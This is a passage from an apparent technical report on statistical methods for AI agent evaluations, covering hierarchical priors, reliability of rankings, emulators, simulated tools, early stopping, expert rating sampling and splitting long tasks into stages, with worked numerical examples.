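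The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on one AI model's answers to general benchmarks. The model scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. Their prior favoured a spread of less than 0.2 between the two domains. The thousands of answers outweighed this prior, but with ten runs per domain, a similar prior would have pulled the two estimates close together. Refitting the statistical model under several reasonable priors shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

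Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, a rule that is unsafe for small samples. If one scaffold's success rate has an interval from 45% to 55% and another's, after a handful of runs, has an interval from 20% to 80%, they would count as equivalent under this rule even though the evaluator knows very little about the second. It is safer to calculate the distribution of the difference between the two rates and check whether it lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 points either way.

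There is some evidence that hierarchical models work well for evaluating agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning moved only a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior would also produce it.

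### Generalizability analysis

A generalizability analysis uses the estimated variances to predict which additional runs would make a conclusion more reliable. Gringras applied it to safety scores, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies it to agent leaderboards. For ranking models on one benchmark with *n* tasks and *a* scaffolds, the reliability is

*R* = *σ*²(model) / (*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × task)/*n* + *σ*²(model × scaffold)/*a* + *σ*²(rest)/(*na*))

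The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The denominator adds to this the variance that can change the models' ranking, such as when a scaffold helps one model more than another. It doesn't include the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 0.63. Doubling the number of tasks raises it to only 0.65. Testing the original 50 tasks in a second scaffold instead takes the same number of runs and raises it to 0.77. With one scaffold, the reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks are used.

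In the data from nine benchmarks, an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. The reliability of these rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, while rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold already had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Absolute scores, which usually matter more for dangerous capabilities, were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

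These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The lowest estimate of agreement between two scaffolds' model rankings was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Repeated runs were also rare, so the analysis couldn't separate run-to-run noise from effects specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task. Repeating even a small subset of the runs would separate them.

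### Unfinished runs

None of these methods corrects for runs that are missing because of the setting under study. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent 100 times with each of two time limits:

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 40 | 90 |
| Successes | 30 | 54 |
| Success rate among finished runs | 75% | 60% |
| Success rate among all runs | 30% | 54% |

The short time limit looks better if the evaluator drops unfinished runs, because only runs on the easiest tasks finish in time. Counting every run reverses the ranking. The same bias can affect comparisons of scaffolds or reasoning effort if one setting makes runs slower.

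Wiedmann and colleagues score only finished runs, which is probably why their two measures ranked the time budget so differently on the galaxy task. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), which varied agents' reasoning effort, likewise limits its statistical conclusions to the 140 valid runs. Reasoning effort most clearly affected resource use. If heavy use also made runs more likely to be invalid, the valid high-effort runs would not be representative of all high-effort runs.

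If an agent runs out of budget before finishing, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, since the evaluation usually measures what the agent can do within that budget. If runs are scored on a scale, an unfinished run can get the same score as a trivial answer. Reporting the completion rate for each configuration also shows whether a setting improved the agent's work or only helped it finish.

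A run lost to a server fault is different, because the agent might have succeeded. It is best to rerun it, but if that is impossible, the evaluator can calculate the result under the two extreme assumptions, as with the faulty runs in Starace's study. Suppose two configurations have 50 and 60 successes in 100 runs, and each lost five of those runs to faults. The gap is 5 points if only the weaker configuration's lost runs would have succeeded, and 15 points if only the stronger one's would have. Dropping the lost runs gives a gap of 10.5 points, but this tends to overstate the slower configuration's success rate, because long runs are more likely both to hit a fault and to fail.

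## How can an emulator stand in for runs that are too expensive?

Computing Sobol indices can take thousands of evaluations, far more than anyone could afford with long agent runs. An emulator reduces the number of real runs needed. It is a statistical model that an evaluator fits to results from a few configurations and then uses to predict the scores of the others, with a stated uncertainty for each prediction. Scientists and engineers developed emulators for slow computer simulations, and the same procedure could work for agents:

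1. Choose a few configurations that cover the range of every factor, for example with a Latin hypercube.
2. Run the agent in each of them and record the success rates.
3. Fit the emulator to most of these rates.
4. Predict the rates held back from the fit and compare the predictions with the measurements.
5. If the predictions are good enough, predict thousands of configurations and compute Sobol indices from the results.
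6. Run the agent in the configuration where another result would help most, often the one with the most uncertain prediction, and fit the emulator again.

Svendsen, Martino and Camps-Valls (2019), in *Active Emulation of Computer Codes with Gaussian Processes*, developed a loop of this kind for simulations used in remote sensing. Ideally the loop would end once the emulator was accurate enough, but measuring the error everywhere would require the runs that the emulator is meant to avoid. They suggest stopping after a fixed number of runs, or when the predictions barely change from one round to the next. The second rule can end the loop too early, because a run in a region the emulator already predicts well barely changes the predictions, even if they are wrong elsewhere.

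An accurate emulator can still be expensive. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* gives an example based on 1,000 evaluations of a model of material strength. At about $10 per run, running each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks once would cost about $710,000 for 1,000 configurations and about $21,300 for 30.

### Predictions from a Gaussian process

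The most common emulator is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. A function called the kernel states how similar. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2*ℓ*²)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two settings of a factor, *s*² is the prior variance (how far scores might lie from the prior mean before any runs), and *ℓ* is the length scale, which controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For a new configuration *x*\*, the predicted mean and variance are

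mean = *m* + **k**ᵀ(**K** + **N**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

variance = *k*(*x*\*, *x*\*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + **N**)⁻¹**k**

The vector **y** contains the measured scores, and *m* is the prior mean. The matrix **K** contains the kernel values between the tested configurations, **k** contains the kernel values between the new configuration and each tested one, and **N** has the noise variance of each measurement on its diagonal. The predicted mean moves from *m* towards the results from nearby tested configurations, and the predicted variance is smallest close to those configurations.

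Suppose an agent's log-odds of success are −1 with a budget of 1 million tokens (a 27% success rate) and +1 with 100 million (73%). The prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the length scale is one factor of ten in tokens, and the noise variance is 0.1. The evaluator wants a prediction for about 32 million tokens, which is one and a half factors of ten above the smaller budget and half a factor below the larger one. Its kernel values are therefore 0.32 and 0.88, and the value between the two tested budgets is 0.14. With only two results, the formula for the mean reduces to

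(0.88 − 0.32) / (1 + 0.1 − 0.14) = 0.58

The variance is 0.25, so the 95% interval for the log-odds runs from −0.40 to 1.56. As a success rate, the prediction is 64%, with an interval of 40% to 83%.

The interval depends heavily on the assumed length scale, and two results are too few to check that assumption. Halving the length scale hardly changes the prediction, which becomes 63%, but widens the interval to between 26% and 89%. In practice, the evaluator estimates the length scale from the data, and a poor estimate can make the interval too narrow.

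Outside the tested range, the emulator's predictions move back towards the prior mean. In the example, it predicts a success rate of 71% at 100 million tokens but only 65% at 1 billion. This could wrongly suggest that a larger budget would not increase a dangerous capability. The evaluator can replace the constant prior mean with a rising trend, but the prediction then depends on that trend continuing.

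An emulator is often unnecessary for the token budget. If the agent doesn't know its budget, runs capped at 100 million tokens already show the success rate at 32 million. The example is more relevant to agents that know their budget, or to factors such as temperature, where every setting needs its own runs.

### Pass-or-fail results and uneven noise

The basic method assumes normally distributed noise, but agent evaluations often produce counts of successes. For *n* runs of one task with success rate *p*, the noise variance of the log-odds is roughly 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)). The example's variance of 0.1 therefore corresponds to about 50 runs at each budget. With 50 runs at a success rate of 2%, the variance would be about 1, ten times as large. If the evaluator enters the same noise variance for every configuration, the emulator will give too much weight to results near 0% and 100%.

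Gaussian-process classification also works for configurations with no successes. It treats the log-odds of success as an unknown curve and each run as a pass or fail with the corresponding probability. The result has no exact formula, so the software approximates it.

Agent-based simulations, in which many simple simulated individuals interact and the outcome changes from run to run, are a close parallel. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024) emulated a simulation of wolves and sheep. They varied the two species' reproduction rates over 30 combinations, ran each ten times, and measured how long the wolves took to die out. In some combinations, the wolves were still alive when the simulation ended, so there was no time to record. They therefore first used a classifier to find the reproduction rates at which the wolves would die out, then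 fitted an emulator of the extinction time to the remaining results. An emulator of the tokens an agent needs to solve a task would also have to deal with missing values, because some runs never solve it.

The noise in the wolf simulation also varied, and was largest when both reproduction rates were low, so the emulator had to estimate the noise as well as the average. With enough repeats of every combination, an analyst can fit one Gaussian process to the averages and another to the logarithm of the variances. Kimpton and colleagues considered their ten repeats too few for this, so they used the software package hetGP, which estimates the average and the noise together. Because hetGP treats its noise estimates as exact, it slightly understates the uncertainty. Mohammadi and colleagues use the estimates of the average and the noise to calculate how much of the total variance comes from the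 inputs and how much from chance.

Noise is simpler to model for pass-or-fail results on a single task, because its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. An average over several tasks doesn't determine the noise in this way. An agent could average 50% by solving every task half the time, or by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest, and its score would vary between runs only in the first case.

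### Unordered settings

Scaffolds such as ReAct and a planner-actor-rater have no numerical order, unlike token budgets, where 32 million lies between 1 and 100 million. One way to handle this is to multiply the kernel by a correlation *ρ* whenever two configurations use different scaffolds. If *ρ* is 1, the emulator treats the scaffolds as identical, and if it is 0, results from one have no effect on predictions for the other.

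Suppose both results in the example came from a ReAct scaffold and the evaluator wants a prediction for another scaffold at 32 million tokens. With a correlation of 0.5, the emulator predicts 57%, with an interval of 19% to 89%. This is only slightly narrower than the interval with no data, 12% to 88%, so the 100 or so ReAct runs provide almost no information about the other scaffold.

The evaluator also has to estimate the correlation between scaffolds. Three scaffolds form only three pairs, too few for a good estimate, and a new scaffold could differ from all of them. It is safer to run every scaffold at a few budgets and use the emulator only to estimate results at the budgets in between.

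### Polynomial chaos expansions

A polynomial chaos expansion is an emulator that predicts the score with a sum of polynomials:

*μ*(*x*) ≈ Σ *cⱼPⱼ*(*x*)

The polynomials *Pⱼ* are chosen to suit the assumed distribution of the factors, so that the square of each averages 1 and the product of any two different ones averages 0. This makes Sobol indices easy to calculate, because the variance of the score is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, and each factor's share comes from the coefficients of the terms that involve it.

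The earlier invented example of two scaffolds and two budgets shows how this works. If *A* and *B* are −1 for the simple scaffold and small budget, and +1 for the structured scaffold and large budget, the four solve rates satisfy

*μ* = 0.35 + 0.10*A* + 0.15*B* + 0.10*AB*

The squares of the last three coefficients are 0.0100, 0.0225 and 0.0100, which equal the variances found earlier for the scaffold, the budget and their interaction. When every factor has two settings, a polynomial chaos expansion is the same as an ordinary regression with interactions.

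The method needs more runs when factors have many settings and nonlinear effects. A polynomial of degree *p* in *d* factors has C(*d* + *p*, *p*) coefficients, and Le Gratiet and colleagues recommend running two to three times as many configurations as there are coefficients. For seven factors, that means about 72 to 108 configurations at degree 2 and 240 to 360 at degree 3. Sparse versions need fewer because they keep only the terms that matter.

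A Gaussian process doesn't require the evaluator to choose a polynomial degree, and it gives an uncertainty for every prediction. To carry this uncertainty over to the Sobol indices, the evaluator can draw many plausible score functions from the fitted process, calculate the indices for each, and report the spread. Using only the predicted means is simpler, but Le Gratiet and colleagues warn that it can bias the indices and hides the emulator's error. With few runs, the predicted means tend to vary less than the true scores because they stay close to the prior mean.

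### Testing an emulator

A closer fit to the data can come with worse predictions, as it did when Liu added two-factor interactions to the additive equation. When there are too few configurations for a separate test set, the evaluator can leave out one at a time, refit the emulator to the others and predict the missing result. For a polynomial fit, there is a formula that gives the same errors without refitting:

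error = (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*) / (1 − *hᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the measured score, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction from the full fit, and *hᵢ* measures how strongly that prediction depends on the configuration's own result.

The comparison must allow for noise in the held-out measurement. In the Gaussian-process example, the interval for the true success rate at 32 million tokens was 40% to 83%, but the interval for a success rate measured from about 50 runs was wider, at 36% to 85%. About 95% of held-out measurements should fall within these wider intervals.

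The choice of which results to hold out also affects what the test measures. Leaving out single configurations tests whether the emulator can fill gaps between budgets it was fitted to. Testing its predictions for a new scaffold or model requires leaving out all the results for one scaffold or model. This second test is harder, and an emulator that passes the first could still fail it.

### Choosing the next configuration

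In the Gaussian-process example, the prediction for budgets between 1 and 100 million tokens is most uncertain at 10 million, where the predicted success rate is 50%, with an interval of 22% to 78%. If about 50 runs at that budget gave a success rate of 50%, the prediction at 32 million tokens would stay at 64%, but its interval would narrow from 40–83% to 50–76%.

According to Le Gratiet and colleagues, the most common rule for choosing the next run is to pick the configuration where the emulator's prediction has the largest variance, but this is not efficient. With many factors, the most uncertain configurations are often in the corners of the tested space, and a run there does little to improve predictions elsewhere. A better rule is to choose the run that most reduces the average uncertainty over all configurations. Kimpton and colleagues used one such rule for 20 more steps, each of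 which could test a new configuration or repeat an old one. The rule placed more repeats where the simulation was noisiest, and the emulator's error on a separate test set fell.

A run with 100 million tokens may cost ten times as much as one with 10 million, so an evaluator should compare runs by the expected reduction in uncertainty per dollar rather than per run.

The best configuration to test for predicting scores may not be the best for measuring influence. In *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes*, Belakaria, Letham and colleagues (2024) measured influence by how steeply the output changes with each input, averaged over all settings. Testing a point close to an existing one is often the best way to learn about a slope, but a rule based on uncertainty about the score would avoid such points. Their rules for choosing tests needed substantially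 fewer evaluations when the budget was small.

This approach may suit agent evaluations less well. Two nearly equal temperatures will probably give nearly equal success rates, and run-to-run noise could easily hide the difference. Slopes are also undefined for scaffolds and other unordered settings. Belakaria and colleagues cite two methods that choose runs to improve Sobol indices directly, though one needs a lot of computation at every step.

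### Score predictors for language-model agents

No published emulator appears to cover the set-up factors of a dangerous-capability test. The closest work on such a test, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), predicts how future models will score on Cybench and on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research, but not how changing the set-up would affect a model's score.

The closest predictor for other agent evaluations comes from Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*. They used public results from four coding benchmarks and gave every language model, scaffold and task a single number. The predicted chance of success is

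*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*(model) + *θ*(scaffold) − *β*(task))))

The two *θ* values are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, and *β* is the difficulty of the task. The equation has no interaction term between model and scaffold, so it can predict results for a pairing that nobody has tested. For new tasks, Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty from the task description, code, tests and reference solution.

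They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Model fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
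| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |

The high scores for new pairings are partly due to differences between tasks. The baseline uses no information about the agent and predicts each task's average solve rate, yet it reaches an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make the predicted scores badly wrong.

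The error in the predicted ability of a new model-scaffold pairing is more useful to an evaluator, and it averaged 0.79 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified. An error of that size could turn a true success rate of 50% into a prediction of 31% or 69%. Testing the agent on about ten random tasks gave an equally good estimate. The method also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from its data.

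Other predictors estimate whether a workflow, a set of linked language-model calls with their own prompts, will solve a task. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) represents the workflow as a graph and trains a small neural network on it. In *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025), a predictor replaced real runs during a search for better workflows. This cut the search cost from $39.83 to zero, not counting the earlier runs needed to train the predictor.

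Such predictors may be able to rule out poor configurations but not identify the best one. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) found that even real runs were unreliable for comparing the top candidates. The best configurations matter most when evaluating a dangerous capability, so an evaluator would still need repeated real runs of the leading few.

### Will the predictions transfer?

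Emulating an agent's score is easiest to justify for ordered factors such as the token budget. AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, a gradual change that a Gaussian process can learn from a few points. Success on a single long task may not rise so gradually. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an emulator fitted at 10 and 100 million could wrongly predict frequent success at 25 million. Averages over many tasks are usually smoother because different tasks become solvable at different budgets.

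There is less reason to expect a smooth pattern across scaffolds. Gringras found that small changes to a scaffold's instructions can have large effects, and Starace's results show that the best scaffold depends on the model. Ge and colleagues' additive equation predicted results for new pairings of model and scaffold well on coding benchmarks, but they warn that it may stop working as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. Ndzomga's predictions of absolute scores also became less accurate when the scaffold changed.

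An emulator fitted to some models' results can also be wrong about a new model. If evaluators had used one fitted to Wiedmann and colleagues' results for the Qwen models to plan tests of Claude Sonnet 5, they would have focused most of the testing on task information, when the time budget mattered more for that model. Evaluators can still use the old emulator to choose which configurations to run first. If the new model's success rates fall outside the predicted intervals, they should give the old results little weight or drop them.

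For most current agent evaluations, the regression and hierarchical models used in factorial experiments are probably a better choice than an emulator. They handle unordered settings easily and need fewer assumptions about smoothness. An emulator becomes more useful when several factors, such as the time limit, the temperature and the length at which compaction starts, have many ordered settings that each need separate runs.

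### Simulated tools

"Emulator" has a second meaning in AI research. In ToolEmu, a system from 2023, a language model simulates an agent's tools. If the agent asks to send an email, the emulating model reads the email tool's description and writes a reply the tool might have given, but no email is sent. *CM2* (2026) describes ToolEmu as effective for finding risky behaviour without building real tools.

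Simulated tools make some runs cheaper and safer, but they don't predict an agent's score. The agent still has to complete the whole run, and the simulator uses tokens of its own. The simulator is also a set-up factor, because a different one could change the agent's score.

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) compares tools imitated by a language model with real tools and with offline programs that act on a real database or set of files. Real tools give the most authentic feedback. Offline programs are cheaper to run, but usually take substantial manual work to build. Language models can imitate a new tool without that work, but *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) warns that these models invent results and lose track of earlier changes. For example, a simulated server might list a file that the agent has already deleted.

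In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check against real tools. They collected about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses, some of them synthetic, for more than 7,000 online services, and trained a small language model to imitate the responses. The table compares this model with GPT-4o, which had instructions but wasn't trained on the pairs. A similarity score of 100 means a response is identical to the real one.

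| Type of request | GPT-4o | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, services seen in training | 53–56 | 89–94 |
| Successful, new services | 63 | 70 |
| Failed, new services | 36 | 94 |

Training the simulator helped greatly with familiar services but only a little with successful requests to new ones. Guo and colleagues also report that agents got similar results with the trained simulator and the real services.

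GPT-4o was worst at imitating failed requests, which matters because agents use error messages to correct their mistakes. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, with the real tools on 50 recorded interactions. Simulators built only from documentation produced generic errors instead of the server's specific codes. Simulators based on the tools' observed behaviour scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity to the real responses.

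If one language model writes the simulated responses and another judges whether they are correct, both may make the same mistake. *EnvSimBench* (2026) calls this circular validation and uses answers verified by a program instead.

Simulated tools are better suited to testing what an agent chooses to do than what it can achieve. An evaluator can learn whether an agent would send a harmful email without sending a real one. But whether an exploit works depends on the target's exact code, and a language model simulating the server can only predict the result. It might accept an attack that would fail or reject a new one that would succeed, so the agent's score would partly measure how well the simulator predicts the results of attacks. A sandbox that runs the real software avoids this problem.

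Before using simulated tools to compare scaffolds, an evaluator can run a few configurations with both the simulated tools and the real ones. If a scaffold adds 20 points with simulated tools but only 5 with real ones, the simulation inflates the scaffold's benefit. This can happen even when the simulated and real tools give similar responses overall, because a single wrong error message at a critical step can decide whether a run succeeds.

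## How can sampling methods reduce the cost of long agent runs?

Evaluators can save money by using an emulator to predict the results of configurations that nobody has run, and by spending less on the configurations they do run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on one pass of nine models through nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Eight passes would have cost about $320,000.

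### Stopping once the estimate is precise

Most evaluators fix the number of runs in advance, so they may keep paying for runs after the score is already precise. AISI's open-source tool optstop, which works with Inspect, decides during the evaluation when to stop. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the procedure:

1. The evaluator divides the evaluation into groups, usually one for each combination of model, benchmark and any other factor that could affect the score, and shuffles the tasks.
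2. After each batch of runs, optstop fits a hierarchical model to every group. For pass-or-fail results, the model produces an estimate of the average success rate and a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the average with 97% probability if the model is right.
3. A group stops when its interval is narrower than a target, such as 5 percentage points. A similar rule stops the repeats of a single task.
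4. A group also stops if its interval has almost ceased to narrow, because more runs would add little.
5. If neither rule applies, the group uses all its planned runs.

Stopping early requires more caution when successes are rare, because a long series of failures can produce a narrow interval before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. With a 5-point target, the interval must therefore be narrower than 1 point before multiplication.

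Pilditch tested optstop on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks run ten times. He ran all 2,000 or so trials in each evaluation and recorded where optstop would have stopped with a 5-point target. The last column shows the average difference between the score at that point and the score from all trials, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Type of score | Trials saved | Average saving | Average difference |
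|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 73% | 0.6 points |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% | 1.1 points |

The stopped and full scores differed by at most 2.2 points in any evaluation. A stricter, question-by-question comparison confirmed that the error was negligible in six of the nine evaluations but was inconclusive for the other three. The average error across all nine was close to zero, but that doesn't guarantee that each stopped score is accurate.

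These comparisons measure how far the results from stopping early differ from those of the full run, not how far they are from the true success rate. In a simulation where Pilditch knew the true rate, intervals that should have contained it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A narrow interval from optstop can therefore make an estimate seem more certain than it is.

Much of the saving was possible because the planned samples were larger than a 5-point target requires. When Pilditch drew random samples the same size as the stopped runs, their average scores on pass-or-fail tests were within 1.7 points of the full result. An evaluator who had calculated the right sample size beforehand would have saved about as much. Optstop's advantage is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how much the results will vary.

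None of the nine evaluations used agents, and agent evaluations usually have far fewer runs to cut. With AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs of each and a run-to-run variance of 0.15, all 355 runs would give a 97% interval about 9 points wide. A target width of 5 points would therefore never stop the evaluation early, but a target of 10 points would stop it after about 280 runs, saving a fifth of the cost, or roughly $700 at $10 per run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that cutting even a few runs is worthwhile when each one is expensive. AISI suggests trying the tool on a completed evaluation first, then having it report possible savings during a full evaluation, before letting it stop runs.

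Evaluators testing for rare capabilities should probably also raise the threshold below which optstop applies the extra caution. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the extra caution stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Pilditch had set the threshold at 10% for this simulation. The default of 1% may be too low for such tests, because the early estimate of 2.7% lies above it.

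Measuring the influence of a set-up factor requires a precise estimate of the difference between two configurations' scores. If each configuration stops when the interval for its own score is 5 points wide, the interval for the difference is about 7 points wide. The two may also stop after different tasks, which loses the benefit of pairing. It is better to run both on the same tasks until the interval for the paired difference reaches the target width.

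### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a success rate is above or below some level. If the evaluator repeats an ordinary significance test after every batch of runs and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall false-alarm rate is about 14%.

Sequential tests correct for repeated checking. Abraham Wald developed the approach for industrial quality control in the 1940s. For example, an evaluator might want to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 40%, with a 5% risk of error either way. In Wald's test, each success adds ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, to a running total, and each failure subtracts ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. The test ends when the total goes above ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, or below −2.94. Five successes in a row would decide for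 the higher rate, and 11 failures in a row for the lower one. If one of the two rates is correct, the test takes about 30 runs on average, compared with 54 for a fixed-size test.

Stopping early saves runs but gives a poor estimate of the success rate. After five successes in a row, the observed rate is 100%, but the true rate could easily be 60%. Sequential tests are therefore better for deciding whether a success rate passes a threshold than for measuring how much each factor matters. Researchers have tried sequential stopping on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, but apparently not on long agent runs.

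### Running fewer tasks

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, as Ge and colleagues' score predictor does. In the simplest version, one run's information about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success on the task. A task with a 50% chance is therefore about five times as informative as one with a 5% chance. An evaluator can estimate the difficulties from earlier models' results and then test a new model only on the most informative tasks.

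Running only a subset of the tasks works very well for benchmarks of simple questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a method called tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The savings on agent benchmarks are much smaller. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30–70% of the time, which cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking of agents.

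This filter drops any task that no earlier model has solved, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a first success on such a task could be the most important result. AISI also notes that new or safety-critical tests may have no bank of tasks with known difficulty.

Using only tasks of middling difficulty can also make the average effect of a set-up factor, such as the scaffold, look larger than it would on the full suite. This is because the same change in the odds of success raises a 50% success rate by more percentage points than a 5% one. A reasonable compromise is to screen factors on the smaller set, then run the most promising configurations on the full suite, including the tasks nobody has solved.

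### Combining cheap and expensive ratings

Some answers need a human expert to judge them, as with a laboratory procedure or a piece of research. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to combine a few expert ratings with many cheap ones. A cheap rater, such as a language model, scores every answer, and the expert scores a random share *π* of them. The estimate is the average over all answers of

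*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *ξ*/*π*

Here *G* is the cheap rating, *H* is the expert's rating, and *ξ* is 1 if the expert rated the answer and 0 otherwise. If the expert checks one answer in ten, each correction counts ten times, because it also stands for nine answers the expert didn't check. On average, the corrections cancel the cheap rater's errors, so a poor cheap rater makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

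The best share for the expert to check is

*π* = √((*c*(cheap)/*c*(expert)) × *M*/(*V* − *M*))

The two *c* terms are the costs per rating, *M* is the cheap rater's mean squared error, and *V* is the variance of the expert's ratings. Suppose the expert costs 100 times as much as the cheap rater, half of the answers are correct, and the cheap rater misjudges about 10% of all answers. The expert should then check about 8% of the answers, and the same precision costs about half as much as it would if the expert rated everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version in which the expert checks more of the answers that the cheap rater is likely to get wrong. This version saves more when some answers are much harder to rate than others.

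Combining an expert's ratings with a cheap rater's may not help when successes are rare. If only 5% of answers are correct, the expert's ratings have a variance of 0.0475. A cheap rater that is wrong 5% of the time has a larger mean squared error, 0.05, so the expert should rate every answer.

The method also reduces only the cost of rating answers, not the cost of the agent runs that produce them. If an expert rating costs $50 and a cheap one $0.50, the method cuts the rating cost in the first example by about half. If each answer also requires a $10 agent run, the saving falls to about a fifth of the total cost.

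The same correction could let an evaluator stop some runs early. For example, 40 of 100 runs might succeed within 10 million tokens. The evaluator could then continue a random 20 of the other 60 to 50 million tokens. If three of these succeed, each represents three runs, and the estimated success rate at 50 million tokens is 49%. This saves the cost of continuing 40 runs past 10 million tokens, but makes the estimate of late successes noisier. As with reading results for smaller budgets from one long run, this is simplest when the agent doesn't know its budget.

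### Dividing a long task into stages

None of these methods helps much when an agent almost never finishes the task. Consider an attack with four stages, where the agent passes each stage 30% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. In 100 full runs, there is a 44% chance of seeing no success at all. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate, is

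√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) = √(0.9919/0.81) = 111%

The alternative is to start separate runs at the beginning of each stage and multiply the success rates. With *n*(*k*) runs of stage *k* and a success rate of *p*(*k*), the relative standard error of the product is roughly

√(Σ (1 − *p*(*k*))/(*n*(*k*)*p*(*k*)))

With 100 runs of each stage, the relative standard error is √(4 × 0.7/30), or 31%. An evaluator would need about 1,300 full runs to get the same precision.

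If every stage takes a quarter of a full run, the 400 stage runs cost the same as 100 full runs that use their whole budget. If full runs end at the first failed stage, they cover only 1.4 stages on average, so the same money would buy about 280 of them, with a relative error of 66%. But failed agents often keep trying until they reach the budget limit, so the advantage of stage runs is usually closer to that in the first comparison.

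The hardest stages need the most runs. If a run costs the same at every stage, the best number of runs for a stage with success rate *p* is proportional to √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so a stage with a 10% success rate should get nine times as many runs as one with a 90% success rate.

Splitting a task into stages also makes it easier to detect how a set-up factor affects a rare success. Suppose a better scaffold raises the success rate of each of four stages from 30% to 40%. The overall rate rises from 0.81% to 2.56%, but 100 full runs with each scaffold would produce only about one success with the original scaffold and two or three with the better one. With 100 runs of each stage per scaffold, the evaluator would have a more than 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

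### Where each stage starts

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each stage starts from the states that the agent would itself reach, in the same proportions. The exact formula is

*P*(success) = *P*(pass 1) × *P*(pass 2 | passed 1) × *P*(pass 3 | passed 1 and 2) × …

Hand-made starting points can break this condition. In the four-stage attack, the agent might start each of the last three stages with an administrator's password half of the time, whatever happened earlier. It passes 50% of the time with the password and 10% without it, which averages to 30%. If the evaluator prepares only one kind of starting point, the result can be wrong in either direction:

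| Starting point for stages 2 to 4 | Success rate per stage | Estimated overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Password half of the time, as in real runs | 30% | 0.81% |
| Password always present | 50% | 3.75% |
| Password never present | 10% | 0.03% |

The starting point also includes the conversation history. An agent that starts at stage three with an empty history lacks the notes and failed attempts it would have had in a full run. This can hurt its performance, but it also leaves more room in the context window. A fresh token budget for every stage gives the agent another advantage over one in a full run.

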